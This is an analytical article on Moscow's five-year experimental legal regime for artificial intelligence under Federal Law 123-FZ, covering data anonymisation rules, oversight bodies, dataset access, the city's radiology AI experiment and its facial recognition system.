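# Moscow's experimental legal regime for artificial intelligence under Federal Law 123-FZ

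## What the law created and who ran it

Moscow's experimental legal regime for artificial intelligence was a set of special rules for companies that develop, use or sell AI in the city. Russia's parliament created it with Federal Law 123-FZ of 24 April 2020, and it ran from 1 July 2020 to 1 July 2025. The law gave the Moscow city government the power to write its own rules for AI. Companies joined by applying to be listed in a register. Registered companies could work on easier terms with anonymised personal data, meaning data altered so that nobody can tie it to a person without additional information.

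An experimental legal regime, also called a regulatory sandbox, is a set of temporary rules for a new technology that apply only in a certain place and to certain participants. The International and Comparative Law Research Center (2021), a Moscow non-profit, compared such regimes in 19 jurisdictions. Governments usually set them up to gather experience before writing a permanent law, or to give developers somewhere to test a product. Some use them to push through a reform in one sector, or to try out a technology that society has not yet agreed on, such as driverless cars.

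The Moscow law covered AI of every kind within one city. Andrey Neznamov, an executive at the state-controlled bank Sberbank, called it a territorial or "horizontal" sandbox in an interview for ICT.Moscow's *Results of 2020* (2020), a review on a technology news site that the city government supports. Three months after the Moscow law, Russia adopted the State Duma's *On Experimental Legal Regimes in the Sphere of Digital Innovations in the Russian Federation* (2020), a law for "vertical" sandboxes, which cover chosen sectors across the country.

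### Why Moscow

The Moscow law followed from a national strategy for AI up to 2030, which President Vladimir Putin approved in October 2019 with the decree *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019). The strategy aimed to win Russian AI a significant share of the world market. Better access to data was among its main tasks, since machine learning depends on representative, relevant and correctly labelled datasets. Russia's rules on personal data made such datasets hard to assemble, and according to the International and Comparative Law Research Center, Russia passed Law 123-FZ to remove that barrier.

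The reasons for starting the experiment in Moscow rather than nationwide are partly inferred. Regional trials were already familiar in Russia. In January 2019 the country had started a ten-year special tax regime for self-employed people in four regions, including Moscow, and a year later it added 19 more. Moscow also had the data and equipment. In *Artificial Intelligence in City Management*, a study that draws on ten anonymous interviews with officials and IT companies, Bardin and Stomin (2021) describe a traffic system that the city launched in 2011. By 2021 it connected about 40,000 traffic lights to 3,700 detectors and more than 2,700 cameras. The law firm Gowling WLG, in *A new experimental legal framework in Russia shows the perils and promise*, expected the regime to help with "Moscow - the Smart City 2030", the city's programme to digitise transport, housing and the economy.

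Two members of the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, wrote the bill. Alexander Zhukov was the Duma's first deputy speaker, and Irina Belykh sat on its committee on legislation. Interfax's *Moscow may serve as AI testing ground* (2020) reports that the bill appeared in the Duma's database on 7 February 2020. It became law eleven weeks later, and according to Gowling WLG, the text hardly changed in that time.

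### What counted as artificial intelligence

Law 123-FZ took its definition of AI from the national strategy. Clifford Chance's *Russia's New Law Encourages Implementation of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Technologies in Moscow* (2020) translates the definition as "a set of technological solutions" that imitates human cognitive functions, including self-learning and the search for solutions without a predefined algorithm, and produces results "at least comparable with results of a human's intellectual activity". The law's list of AI technologies includes computer vision, natural language processing, speech recognition and synthesis, and decision support.

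A chatbot that runs on a large language model meets both conditions. It learned from text how to produce its answers, which nobody wrote in advance, and they are comparable to what a person would write. An older kind of chatbot, which matches a customer's words to a menu and returns a stock reply, is harder to classify because it imitates conversation but follows a script and learns nothing. Whether it qualifies depends on whether the word "including" in the definition makes self-learning an example of a cognitive function or a requirement for every AI system.

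A traffic light that changes every sixty seconds fails the first condition of the test because it follows a fixed rule and imitates no cognitive function. It arguably meets the second, since its results are comparable with those of a police officer who directs traffic by judgement. The answer may change if Moscow's traffic system controls the light, because Bardin and Stomin describe that system as equipped with constantly learning AI.

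Naumov, Chekhovskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Legal Aspects of the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report from Moscow's Higher School of Economics, observe that the Russian concept of AI rests on a comparison with human abilities. They contrast it with several American definitions, including one from the US Department of Defense that covers techniques for processing information to carry out a goal-directed task. Under that wording, even a traffic light with a sensor in the road and a single fixed rule could count as AI. The Russian test is narrower, but somebody has to judge what a cognitive function is. That judgement mattered in Moscow because only companies that worked with AI, or planned to, could join the regime.

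### Aims and principles

Article 3 of the law sets four aims:

- to raise the population's quality of life;
- to make state and municipal administration more effective;
- to make businesses more effective as they introduce AI;
- to form a comprehensive system of rules for AI on the basis of the experiment's results.

The International and Comparative Law Research Center thought the aims were so abstract that the project's success would be very hard to judge after five years, especially since no legal act contained criteria of effectiveness. The last aim is the easiest to check, by looking at whether Russia later adopted general rules for AI and whether they drew on Moscow's experience. The other three are harder to check because the law set no baseline or target for them, and the city was introducing digital services under other programmes at the same time.

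The article's principles are transparency of the regime, protection of people's rights together with the security of the individual, society and the state, and non-discriminatory access to the results of AI. The national strategy has similar principles, but in the presidential decree, transparency means that people can explain how an AI system works and reaches its results, and that users have non-discriminatory access to information about its algorithms. Because Law 123-FZ requires transparency of the regime rather than of the AI system, a company could, on that wording alone, comply while using a model whose decisions nobody could explain.

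### What the city could regulate

The city government could set the conditions, requirements and procedure for developing, introducing and using AI in Moscow. It could also decide when and how people might use AI's results. For example, it could make a rule on when a city office may rely on a program's recommendation. According to the Association of European Businesses' *Experimental AI regime to be introduced in Moscow*, an alert by the law firm CMS, the city would also determine when and how owners of urban cameras could hand over their images. The federal communications ministry had to approve the city's rules for processing anonymised data. Under the bill, all acts the city adopted under these powers would lapse when the experiment ended.

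These powers were narrower than the word "sandbox" can suggest. Gowling WLG describe a digital sandbox as a territory where companies may develop and test technologies that fall outside current legislation. Technologies that existing rules forbid are a different case. Law 123-FZ amended one other federal statute, the personal data law, in Articles 6 and 10. Russian traffic law still required a driver in every car, including a self-driving one, and a city order could hardly have set that aside. A participant that broke existing legislation could lose its place on the register. The regime therefore suited products that lacked data or clear local rules much better than products that a federal prohibition held back.

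### Joining and leaving the register

An applicant had to be a company or individual entrepreneur registered in Moscow. It had to develop, use or sell AI technologies, or goods and services that use them, or plan to do so. The entrepreneur, or the company's directors and senior executives, could have no outstanding conviction for an economic crime or for any crime of medium gravity or worse. A successful applicant became a participant when the city entered it in the register.

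These conditions concern the applicant and say very little about the project. Some sandboxes elsewhere ask for much more, as the International and Comparative Law Research Center's survey makes plain. India's central bank, for example, runs its sandbox for financial technology in five stages:

| Stage | Length |
|---|---|
| Preliminary selection | 4 weeks |
| Assessment of benefits and risks with the applicant | 4 weeks |
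| Drafting of exceptions from the rules | 3 weeks |
| Testing | 12 weeks |
| Final evaluation | 4 weeks |

At the end, the participant submits a report and the bank decides whether the product is viable. India's securities regulator expects applicants to bring a test plan with clear goals and success criteria. The entry conditions in Law 123-FZ include nothing similar. If the city wanted to examine projects before they began, it had to write that requirement itself, and a company's place on the register does not prove that anyone had assessed its product.

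The main benefit of joining was access to data. Bardin and Stomin also report plans for a shared infrastructure in which participants could develop products together, and for a simpler way to gain the city as a customer. A participant could offer its product to the Moscow government, which might then buy it through public procurement or set up a public-private partnership. For a small developer, this may have mattered as much as the data. The IT companies Bardin and Stomin interviewed counted the lack of a stable market among the five main barriers to AI in Russia, and they wanted the state to be a guaranteed buyer. In return, participants had to store the anonymised data in Moscow and could not pass it to anyone outside the regime.

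A participant could leave on request. It also lost its place if the company closed or reorganised, or if the entrepreneur gave up the business. The other grounds for removal were giving knowingly false information in the application, no longer meeting the entry conditions, and breaking existing law. A former participant had no right to further data and had to destroy what it held. When the experiment ended, participants still in the register also had to destroy the data they held.

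### The Department of Information Technologies

The Moscow government as a whole formally managed the regime, but its Department of Information Technologies, headed by Eduard Lysenko, did much of the practical work. The department is responsible for the city's digital systems. In December 2020, after six months of the regime, Ivan Buturlin, the department's head of AI, described its preparations to ICT.Moscow. The department had identified city data that could help retrain AI models, as well as legal barriers to AI. It had begun to collect requests for AI products from different branches of the urban economy, and was assembling datasets to offer to participants. Buturlin called the start of the experiment "a huge step" towards a flexible way of introducing AI, and expected the first examples and results in 2021.

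A separate city decree, the Regulations on the implementation of the experimental legal regime in the field of application of AI technologies in Moscow, set out the working rules. Ksenia Belikova, a professor at Kutafin Moscow State Law University, analyses the decree and the federal law in *Experimental Legal Framework of Artificial Intelligence in Russia (the Example of Moscow)*. She treats a number of their provisions, such as the changes to the rules on personal data, as an objective consequence of the move to a data economy. She also finds shortcomings in the rules. She thinks citizens' fears and prejudices cancel out a good part of AI's benefits and probably need to be addressed separately.

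Putting so much in one department had advantages. Its officials knew the city's data, and a developer that needed both a dataset and a rule change could ask for them in the same place. But the city also wrote the rules, supplied the data and was a likely buyer of the products. A buyer keen to use a system has some reason to be lenient about the rules for it, so it mattered a good deal who oversaw the city.

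### The Coordination Council

That task belonged to the Coordination Council, which the law provided for. The city approved the council's statute with Order No. 2135-PP of 3 December 2020, five months after the regime began. *Experimental legal regime in order to create the necessary conditions*, a review of the law four years after its adoption, relies on this order among other acts.

The Council had to monitor the experiment and develop a strategy for improving it. When the experiment ended, the Council had to send the federal government proposals on whether to amend Russian law. Lidings also describes this last duty in *Starting from 1 July 2020 an experiment will be conducted in Moscow*. According to Bardin and Stomin, the Council's members came from the Moscow government, the federal government, the Presidential Administration, the Federation Council (the upper house of parliament) and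 Sberbank.

These duties gave the Council no power to suspend a project. The city managed the regime, and the grounds for removing a participant from the register did not include a decision of the Council. The Council could presumably have voiced concerns, and any city office would have taken a warning from the Presidential Administration seriously. But that influence was political, depended on who attended and what they cared about, and gave no rights to residents who objected to a project.

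The Council had some independence from the city, since most of its member institutions did not answer to the mayor and the city had to agree the Council's statute with the federal government. But some members had an interest in the experiment's success. The Council monitored the Moscow government, which was itself a member. Sberbank, another member, was developing AI, and in 2020 it took part in an informal consortium of driverless vehicle makers that sent the federal government proposals for new rules. Sberbank executive Neznamov also told ICT.Moscow that "we" had drafted a method for anonymising personal data and offered to try it out in Moscow. Bardin and Stomin mention no seat for a consumer group, a human rights body or independent researchers. Federal officials could check the city's ambitions and had reason to, but the membership offered much less protection against a mistake that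 the city, the federal authorities and a large developer were all inclined to make.

### A framework law and its critics

Lawyers noticed early how much the law left open. Maxim Ali, a partner at the firm Maxima Legal, described it as a framework, with city by-laws to supply a significant part of the rules, such as those on specific technologies. *Maxim Ali has commented on an experimental law for artificial intelligence*, the firm's summary of his remarks, reports that he welcomed the federal definitions. He also singled out the duty to destroy data when a participant leaves as a rare case of a Russian data initiative that considered ordinary users as well as the market. The firm Lidings was more reserved. It wrote that the experiment would accumulate a large amount of anonymised data, which called for additional guarantees for citizens and obligations for participants that the authorities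 had yet to adopt.

Gowling WLG noted that the law did not settle how the authorities would protect citizens' privacy, or who would be liable if somebody failed to anonymise data properly. The firm also reported a bill in the Duma to postpone the law until July 2025, the month the experiment was due to end. The bill's explanatory note cited serious and legitimate concerns among citizens about AI, including tracking and facial recognition. The delay would have given parliament time to settle issues such as officials' responsibility for misuse of personal data. The bill drew negative comments at its first reading, and the regime went ahead on its original timetable.

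The argument for a framework law is that parliament does not yet know which rules suit AI and can use an experiment to find out. A city order is quicker to change than a federal statute, and an error in it affects one city for a limited time. Neznamov wanted as many sandboxes as possible because he thought any innovation, and AI especially, requires special regulation. He also thought that some technical details are impractical to fix in legislation and belong in standards, which is persuasive for the format of a dataset or the procedure for testing a model.

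This argument is much less persuasive for liability. It does not take five years of trials to decide whether a person harmed by badly anonymised data should be able to sue someone, and a sandbox can fix such rules while staying flexible elsewhere. India's securities regulator considers exemptions case by case, depending on the product being tested, but grants none from investor protection, customer identification or anti-money-laundering rules. The Russian parliament could have set similar fixed rules in the statute and left the rest to the city.

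## Access to personal data

Russia's personal data law of 2006 covers any information that relates, directly or indirectly, to an identified or identifiable person. This includes a name and address, and also a medical scan marked only with a patient number if someone can trace the number to the patient. Whoever decides why and how to process such data is an "operator", which may be a ministry, a hospital, a company or a private individual. An operator needs a legal ground to process the data. The person's consent is one ground, and others include performing a contract and carrying out a public body's duties.

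Stricter rules apply to biometric data and to "special categories" of data, which concern race, nationality, political views, religious or philosophical beliefs, health and intimate life. Data is biometric if it describes physiological or biological features that can identify a person and the operator uses it for that purpose. A photograph is therefore biometric data when an office gate uses it to check faces against a staff list, but probably not when it is used to train a program to count pedestrians, although it is still personal data.

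### Why anonymised data is still personal data

Russian law counts data as anonymised even if additional information would reveal whose it is. A hospital that replaces names with codes and stores the list of codes separately has anonymised its records, even though anyone with the list can identify the patients. European Union law calls this pseudonymisation and reserves the word "anonymous" for information that no longer relates to an identifiable person. Russian law treats anonymisation as one way of processing personal data, and the result is still personal data, so the operator needs a legal ground to use it or pass it on.

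A hypothetical example shows why this caution makes sense. Suppose a hospital deletes the name from a chest scan but leaves the patient's sex, full date of birth and district, which has 100,000 residents. With 80 possible birth years, 365 days and two sexes, there are 80 × 365 × 2 = 58,400 combinations, or fewer than two residents per combination on average. If birthdays are spread evenly, about 18% of residents have a combination that no one else in the district has. Someone who knows a neighbour's date of birth may be able to find the neighbour's scan.

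The risk is greater if the dataset covers only some of the residents. Suppose it has scans of 10,000 residents and the curious person knows that the neighbour is one of them. There is then about an 84% chance that no other patient in the dataset has the same combination.

Removing detail from the birth date helps a great deal:

| Birth information left in the record | Combinations with sex | Average residents per combination |
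|---|---|---|
| Full date | 58,400 | 1.7 |
| Month and year | 1,920 | 52 |
| Year only | 160 | 625 |

The year of birth is probably enough for a program that looks for tumours in adults but nearly useless for one that assesses newborn babies, so the safest version of a dataset may also be the one developers least want. A scan with the full birth date arguably still meets the definition of anonymised data, because identifying the patient requires "additional information", such as knowing a neighbour's birthday.

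### The rules of 2020

Before Law 123-FZ, operators could already process anonymised data without consent for statistics and research, but building a commercial AI product did not fit easily under either purpose. Health data was harder still to use, because the exceptions for special categories of data included none for research. A doctor bound by medical confidentiality could use a scan to make a diagnosis, but a software company generally needed written consent from each patient whose scan it used to train a model. The consent form had to include the patient's name, address and identity document, the purpose, the data covered and the intended actions. Patients could later withdraw their consent.

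Law 123-FZ removed this obstacle with two additions to the personal data law. Point 9.1 of Article 6(1) allows anonymised data to be processed to make state or municipal administration more effective, and for the other purposes of Law 123-FZ, in the manner and on the conditions set by that law. Part 2.1 of Article 10 does the same for anonymised data on "the state of health". Amendments in 2021 and 2024 added references to the federal sandbox law and to datasets. Neither set of rules existed in April 2020.

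The purposes were as broad as the law's aims, so it is hard to think of a useful AI product they would exclude. The exception for sensitive data was much narrower. It covered anonymised health data but not the other special categories, such as data about religion.

The law mainly limited who could receive the data. Operators could pass it only to participants in the regime, according to the Association of European Businesses. The data also had to be stored in Moscow, a requirement Gowling WLG contrasted with ordinary cloud practice. A developer that rented processors in another region could not simply copy the data there, even if the data centre was well protected. The rule kept the data within reach of the authorities who ran the experiment, but a data centre's location does little to prevent theft over the internet.

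Participants must destroy the data, and the personal data law defines destruction as making the contents impossible to restore in the information system or destroying the physical media. This definition is clear enough for a folder of scans but harder to apply to a model trained on them. The company can reasonably keep the model if nobody can recover anything about a patient from it; otherwise, the company has arguably kept some of the data too.

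A July 2022 amendment to the personal data law added a second federal check, alongside the communications ministry's approval of the city's data rules. State bodies must now obtain the federal data protection authority's agreement to any rules on handing over or publishing anonymised data. The authority has up to thirty days to respond.

### Law 233-FZ and the datasets

On 8 August 2024 the president signed Law 233-FZ, which amended both the personal data law and Law 123-FZ. Most of it took effect on 1 September 2025, according to DataGuidance's note on the signing, *Russia*. The Moscow regime's five-year term had ended by then. The amendments also extended the title of Law 123-FZ to cover the processing of personal data "when forming regional datasets" and access to those datasets, in addition to the experiment.

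A dataset in this sense is a group of anonymised records that share some feature, such as age or district. Article 13.1 of the personal data law, which governs the federal datasets, requires that further processing not make it possible to tell whose data it is. Unlike the general definition of anonymisation, this condition makes no allowance for additional information. Read literally, it would exclude the scan with the full birth date. Regional datasets, the Moscow counterpart, are held in the city's own system under Articles 6.1 and 6.2 of Law 123-FZ.

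Under the federal procedure, the Ministry of Digital Development, the successor to the communications ministry, sends an operator a demand that lists the data it wants and sets a deadline. The operator must anonymise the data by methods that the government has approved together with the Federal Security Service (FSB), and send the result to a state information system, where the ministry assembles the datasets. Denuo's *Russia introduces law on anonymised datasets* (2024), a law firm's update, stresses that the ministry can make this demand of any operator. In 2020 the state had offered data to companies that applied for it, and the new law also lets it require companies to hand data over.

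In Moscow, the ministry does not send its demands directly to operators in the cases that Article 6.2 covers, but Denuo notes that it can request data from the city's system. Artem Olifirenko, a master's student at Saratov State Law Academy who also works as a data protection specialist, writes in *Legal Regulation of the Processing and Use of Faces and Voices* (2025) that the suppliers to that system are state and municipal bodies and organisations under their control.

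Article 13.1 bans special categories of personal data from datasets, but it makes an exception for the anonymised health data that Law 123-FZ had allowed in 2020. A federal dataset can therefore include anonymised scans. Denuo and DataGuidance both report the ban without this exception, and Denuo names health among the banned categories.

State and municipal bodies, and the organisations under them, can use the federal datasets. So can Russian citizens and companies, if they meet a list of conditions:

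- they are in the register of personal data operators;
- Russian citizens without a second nationality, or Russian public bodies, control more than half of the company's votes;
- neither the citizen nor the company's chief executive has foreign citizenship or an outstanding conviction;
- neither has faced prosecution in the past five years for certain crimes involving computers or secrets;
- they are not on the official lists of extremists and terrorists.

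If a private operator supplied the data and had collected or updated it within the previous three years, only public bodies may use the resulting dataset in the first year. This gives the company some protection against competitors using its recent customer data, but not against the state, which has immediate access.

All users must work inside the state system and may not copy or remove a dataset. In 2020, participants received the data and stored it themselves. A company's staff can still misuse their access, and its passwords can still leak, but the company no longer has a copy that it must guard and later destroy.

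The law forbids processing a dataset in any way that could harm life or health, insult morality, violate people's rights, or damage the environment, national security or cultural heritage. DataGuidance reports the same ban for Moscow's regional datasets. For federal datasets, the FSB may also block the release of results that could harm defence or state security, and foreigners may not receive results unless a treaty, federal law or presidential decision allows it. These prohibitions are broad and rather vague. A developer would have trouble knowing in advance, for example, whether a project could be judged an insult to morality.

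### Faces and voices

The most contentious change applies only to Moscow, where operators may send images of people's faces and recordings of their voices to the regional system without consent, DataGuidance reports. Federal datasets may not contain biometric data. The two-part definition of biometric data helps explain how this transfer can be lawful, because an image that nobody uses to identify a person falls outside it. Olifirenko considers this distinction a formality and thinks faces and voices are biometric data whatever the law calls them.

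Faces also seem hard to anonymise. An operator can delete the name attached to a photograph, but a friend or a facial search engine can still recognise the person in it. Blurring the face prevents this but ruins the image for many kinds of training. DataGuidance describes the faces and voices as part of the anonymised data that operators send. Denuo writes that the regional system may contain biometric data and that the ministry can request it only after anonymisation. This suggests that some biometric data may reach the city in a form that still identifies people.

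It is not certain that residents can refuse the use of their data. Olifirenko writes that under Article 6.1(4) of Law 123-FZ the operator must notify the person, may proceed only if the person does not object, and must destroy the data after an objection. DataGuidance mentions the absence of consent but not a right to object. Article 13.1 of the personal data law does not provide for notice or objection, but it governs the federal datasets, so it does not settle the question for Moscow. Olifirenko is also sometimes inexact about the statutes. For example, he derives permission to use faces and voices partly from Article 10(2.1), which concerns only health. His account of the right to object may well be correct, but it needs confirmation from the text of Article 6.1.

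If the right exists, its value depends on how the notice reaches people. A clinic can write to its patients, but an operator with recordings of passers-by usually does not know who they are and would have to identify them to ask whether it may use their anonymised images. A general announcement on a website would avoid that problem, but few of the people affected would see it.

### Rules and systems in place

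The federal government set out requirements, permitted methods and a procedure for anonymising personal data in Decree No. 1154 (2025), which the FSB agreed to beforehand. The decree has been in force since 1 September 2025. Elizaveta Sorokina (2025) confirms in *New Requirements for the Anonymisation of Personal Data*, a note for the consultancy Cross Technologies, that the changes to the personal data law took effect on the same day.

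The federal system builds on the Unified Information Platform of the National Data Management System, which has existed since 2021 for sharing government data. In February 2025 the ministry published a draft decree that would put the federal datasets on this platform, with a separate subsystem for anonymised data. Olifirenko found in May 2025 that the platform's user instructions did not yet describe the restricted access that the law requires. There is much less evidence about Moscow. Law 233-FZ provides for a regional system, but neither Denuo nor Olifirenko describes one in operation or names a company that has trained a model in it.

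### Re-identification through trained models

Even a well-run system may have a weakness at its exit. Olifirenko argues that a model trained on anonymised data can give people away although the data itself did not. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The law controls the data that goes into training. It requires operators to anonymise the data by approved methods before anyone trains a model on it.
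2. Training turns the records into numerical parameters, and these can preserve traits that set one person apart, such as habits of speech or behaviour.
3. Somebody with access to the model may therefore be able to infer sensitive facts about a person or work out whose data it learned from. One method is model inversion, in which an attacker uses a model's outputs to reconstruct what it was trained on. Combining the outputs with outside sources makes this easier.
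4. The law has no category for models of this kind and does not require anyone to test a finished model for the danger.
5. So a lawful source of data does not guarantee a safe model, and a leak of the model's parameters could be as harmful as a leak of the original personal data.

The state answers this argument mostly with safeguards around the datasets. Under the draft anonymisation rules that Olifirenko examined, nobody should be able to link the data back to a person, even with all the data from before and after anonymisation and access to outside sources. Operators would have to store identifying and anonymised data separately, encrypt them and log access. The system admits only vetted users and doesn't let them take anything out of a dataset. If anonymisation met the draft's standard, the argument's second premise would be false, because the model would have no personal traits to learn.

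That standard is very hard to meet for faces and voices, because the trait that identifies a person is often the one that makes the recording useful. The argument is much weaker for a table of traffic counts by district. Its strength also depends on the kind of model, since a program that sorts scans into healthy and suspicious is less likely to reproduce personal details than one that generates speech. Olifirenko did not test models trained on Moscow's datasets, so he identifies a possible route to re-identification but not how often anyone could use it.

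Olifirenko's fourth premise is stronger than his claim that the law sets no limits on harmful training. Training is a form of processing, and Article 13.1 forbids processing data or obtaining results in ways that could lead to a violation of people's rights. This surely covers a model that exposes patients' personal data. But the article provides no way to discover such a model, since it requires no test before the model leaves the system. Olifirenko lists resistance to inversion among the checks during training, but the article he cites for it contains only the general ban. The rule against removing datasets does not clearly help either. The law treats the results of processing separately from the datasets, so if a trained model counts as a result, a user may take it out of the system.

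Olifirenko proposes that the ministry fill the gap with an order. It would classify models by their risk of identifying people, and require tests before release and again during use. Developers would have to state the purpose of training in advance, and could not use the models for commercial profiling or for judging people's trustworthiness without their consent. Training would take place only in accredited computing environments, with quarterly audits. In *Legal Regulation of Anonymised Personal Data*, Shchennikova (2025) argues more broadly for comprehensive rules on both the process of anonymisation and the concept of anonymised data.

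Testing the finished model is the most important of these proposals, because it would catch failures of anonymisation that earlier checks missed. It would also be fairly cheap where the state already controls the computers used for training. A ban on certain purposes is harder to enforce once a model has left the system, since the company that trained it for one task can often adapt it to another.

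## What the regime changed in medicine and facial recognition

Moscow was already using AI to read medical scans and recognise faces when the regime began on 1 July 2020, and both programmes grew quickly over the next five years. Because they predate the regime, it is sensible to count a project as a result of the regime only if a registered participant ran it or it relied on a rule that Law 123-FZ changed. This test would include a project in which a start-up joined the register and trained a program on anonymised clinic records without the patients' consent, but would exclude a camera that the city ran under older rules, even if the city installed it in 2022.

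The test may overstate the regime's effect, since a participant might have built the same product without it. It can also leave out any encouragement the law gave to officials who did not use its rules, which matters for facial recognition.

### Participants and their projects

An official count of participants is hard to find. According to Clifford Chance's *Moscow acts as test bed for Russian AI regulation* (2020), the city had to keep a public register, so a list of companies should exist. But *What is “Regulatory Path” for Russia?* (Neznamov, Chache and Churilova, 2025) describes the regime without naming a participant or a project. All three authors work at Sberbank, which had a seat on the Coordination Council. The paper does name companies that test driverless vehicles in federal sandboxes. Though published in the year the regime ended, it says that AI products with a proven benefit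 "will be implemented" in Moscow. Companies may still have used the regime, but these sources give very little evidence for assessing its effects.

In April 2022 the city opened some of its data to developers through a page on its website that offers anonymised datasets and collects proposals for AI projects. ICT.Moscow's *Moscow’s Special Project for Interaction with AI Developers* lists data on cultural events, yards, roads, rubbish containers, air and soil. The launch announcement, ICT.Moscow's *AI Developers to Get Access to De-Identified Data Sets of Moscow* (2022), also lists data on calls to contact centres and transactions in the city's information systems. Applicants had to describe their project and models and name any legal barriers. The Department of Information Technologies and other city departments reviewed the proposals. By April 2023 the page had received 30 applications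 and more than 4,000 visits, and users had downloaded the datasets about 400 times.

The page may have served the regime in part. Its question about legal barriers is what one would expect from a sandbox, and a company might need an exception from the personal data law to use records of calls to a contact centre, because they concern people. But a company hardly needs one to study soil, and ICT.Moscow does not connect the page to Law 123-FZ or the register. The page's 30 applications are therefore not a count of the regime's participants.

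### The legal basis of the radiology experiment

Moscow's best-documented medical AI project, the city's experiment with computer vision (AI that interprets images), has a legal basis separate from Law 123-FZ. *PhthisisBioMed Artificial Medical Intelligence* (Gogoberidze, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that looks for lung disease in chest X-rays and was tested in the experiment. The paper gives the experiment's regulatory basis as city order No. 1543-PP of 21 November 2019 and a related order of the health department. The city issued its order five months before Russia adopted Law 123-FZ. Three of the paper's authors work at the Moscow Center for Diagnostics and Telemedicine, the city institution that runs the experiment, so they were well placed to know its legal basis.

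Law 123-FZ did not change the rules on medical devices, and ICT.Moscow treats the city's radiology experiment as separate from the regime the law created. The two are easy to confuse because both were called an "experimental legal regime". Anna Meshcheryakova used the term for the radiology experiment in July 2020, the month the Moscow regime began. She headed Third Opinion, a medical AI company that was taking part, and told ICT.Moscow that companies in the experiment could offer services missing from clinical guidelines and standards of care, and did not have to register them as medical devices.

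The waiver more likely followed from the experiment's status as research. The Moscow Department of Health's *Moscow Experiment on the Use of Computer Vision in Radiation Diagnostics* (2023) describes a clinical trial that an ethics committee had approved. The programs' output carried the label "For Research Purposes Only".

The two experiments also seem to have admitted different companies. Only companies registered in Moscow could join the Moscow regime. PhthisisBioMed, which developed the chest X-ray program, has its address in Chistopol, Tatarstan, and the health department also reports companies from Austria, Israel, India and South Korea. A company from elsewhere could have set up a Moscow subsidiary, but neither source mentions such a requirement.

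The regime most plausibly affected medicine through its 2020 exception for anonymised health data, which could have helped developers train programs on Moscow scans. But in at least one part of the experiment, according to *A 178-clinical-center experiment of integrating AI solutions for lung pathology diagnosis*, the organisers gave developers no labelled chest X-rays for training in 2020, because they did not want programs tuned to particular hospitals. Developers received only two sets of 100 X-rays, without diagnoses, to check that their programs met the minimum requirements.

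On this evidence, the radiology experiment fails the test. It had its own legal basis and entry rules, and it would very probably have gone ahead without the Moscow regime. Some of its companies may also have joined the register and used city data under Law 123-FZ, in which case part of their work would pass.

### How the radiology experiment worked

The experiment uses a citywide network that connects about 1,300 scanners and X-ray machines with more than 5,000 radiologists. The network sends new scans to the AI services automatically. A service marks suspected disease on the image, estimates its probability and drafts a report, but the doctor always makes the final decision. The city pays the developer a grant for each patient examination its program analyses.

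Vasilev, Rumyantsev and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography*, followed one breast cancer program, Celsus Mammography, through the checks:

1. A radiologist tried its main functions on four studies, to weed out unfinished software cheaply.
2. The program then scored 100 mammograms, half of them with signs of disease. To pass, it needed an AUC of at least 0.81. AUC is the chance that a program gives a higher score to a random scan with disease than to a random scan without it, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The organisers took 0.81 from the lower end of the range for radiologists.
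3. Once the program was working on live scans, the organisers counted its technical defects every month. Above 10%, they advised the developer to find the cause and update the program.
4. An expert radiologist also reviewed a random sample each month, 20 studies at first and 80 from January 2022.

The developer received the results and radiologists' comments, and updated the program. This is a strength of the design, because developers elsewhere often validate a program once on a fixed set of scans and learn much less about how it behaves on other machines or after an update.

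The experiment also became large. After almost a year, it included 38 services from more than 20 companies (ICT.Moscow, 2020). By March 2025, 52 AI models had processed 13,925,132 studies, according to Vasilev and colleagues.

Some of the counts in between are hard to reconcile. The health department gives 65 units of software for 2020–2022, more than the 52 models for the longer period, perhaps because it counted versions or functions separately. It also reports scans from 8.5 million patients but probably means 8.5 million studies, since ICT.Moscow's *AI-based Services in Radiology* gives a total of just over 8 million images a month later.

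### Accuracy and failures

The health department reports that the programs improved a good deal in two years:

| Type of scan | Average AUC, 2020 | Average AUC, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| CT of the chest | 0.71–0.80 | 0.94–0.99 |
| Chest X-ray | 0.68–0.82 | 0.88 |
| Mammography | 0.68 | 0.77 |

The 2022 average for mammography is still below the 0.81 that Celsus needed to pass its test. The two figures may come from different samples, and live scans are usually harder to read than a prepared set. Celsus did better than the average. Its AUC rose from 0.73 to 0.91, and its sensitivity, the share of abnormal mammograms it detected, rose from 0.62 to 0.85. The share of healthy women it wrongly flagged fell from 16% to 7%.

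Technical defects, such as returning no result or analysing only some of a woman's four images, fell from 9% of studies to 1%. The expert's score for the program's work on live scans rose much less, from 63.4 to 72.0 out of 100, so radiologists still had plenty to correct. Two of the paper's authors work for the developer of Celsus, and most of the others work for the institution that runs the experiment.

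The published results may also overstate how well the technology works because of what researchers excluded. *AI-Based CXR First Reading* compared a chest X-ray program with the reports of 226 Moscow radiologists in November and December 2020. The researchers excluded 621 of the 5,373 X-ray studies, or nearly 12%, for faults such as a side view or a rotated patient. That is reasonable for testing how well the program reads a proper X-ray, but a busy hospital also produces faulty ones. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, a study of bleeding in the brain across 67 Moscow hospitals, included only services that had passed every stage of the experiment's checks, so it cannot show how many services failed them.

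The developer of the PhthisisBioMed program would have gained little from easier access to anonymised scans unless they came with reliable diagnoses. This complicates the idea, central to Law 123-FZ, that developers mainly lack data. The company first trained the program on about 300,000 images. It then found that experienced doctors often disagreed about what an image showed, and switched to 8,662 images that well-qualified radiologists had relabelled. The program reached an AUC of 0.965 in its calibration test for the Moscow experiment.

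AI has since become part of ordinary care. In 2023 the city added AI-assisted double reading of screening mammograms to compulsory health insurance. The Celsus system was added after two years and nine months of testing. *Outliers and anomalies in training and testing datasets for AI-powered morphometry* confirms that in Moscow a program now does one of the two readings in place of a second radiologist.

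The health department also reports that AI cut the time doctors spend describing screening mammograms and chest X-rays by 90%. Even if this figure holds up, it does not show whether doctors now miss fewer cancers. A doctor in a hurry may accept the program's draft without checking it, a habit that Gogoberidze and colleagues warn about.

### Facial recognition before the law

The city's facial recognition system is also older than the regime. Cameras send images to a data centre managed by the Department of Information Technologies. The system compares faces with police wanted lists and sends matches to the police, who can also apply for recordings. Umberto Bacchi reported for the news site Context in late 2020 that the network had more than 105,000 cameras and had become fully operational that year.

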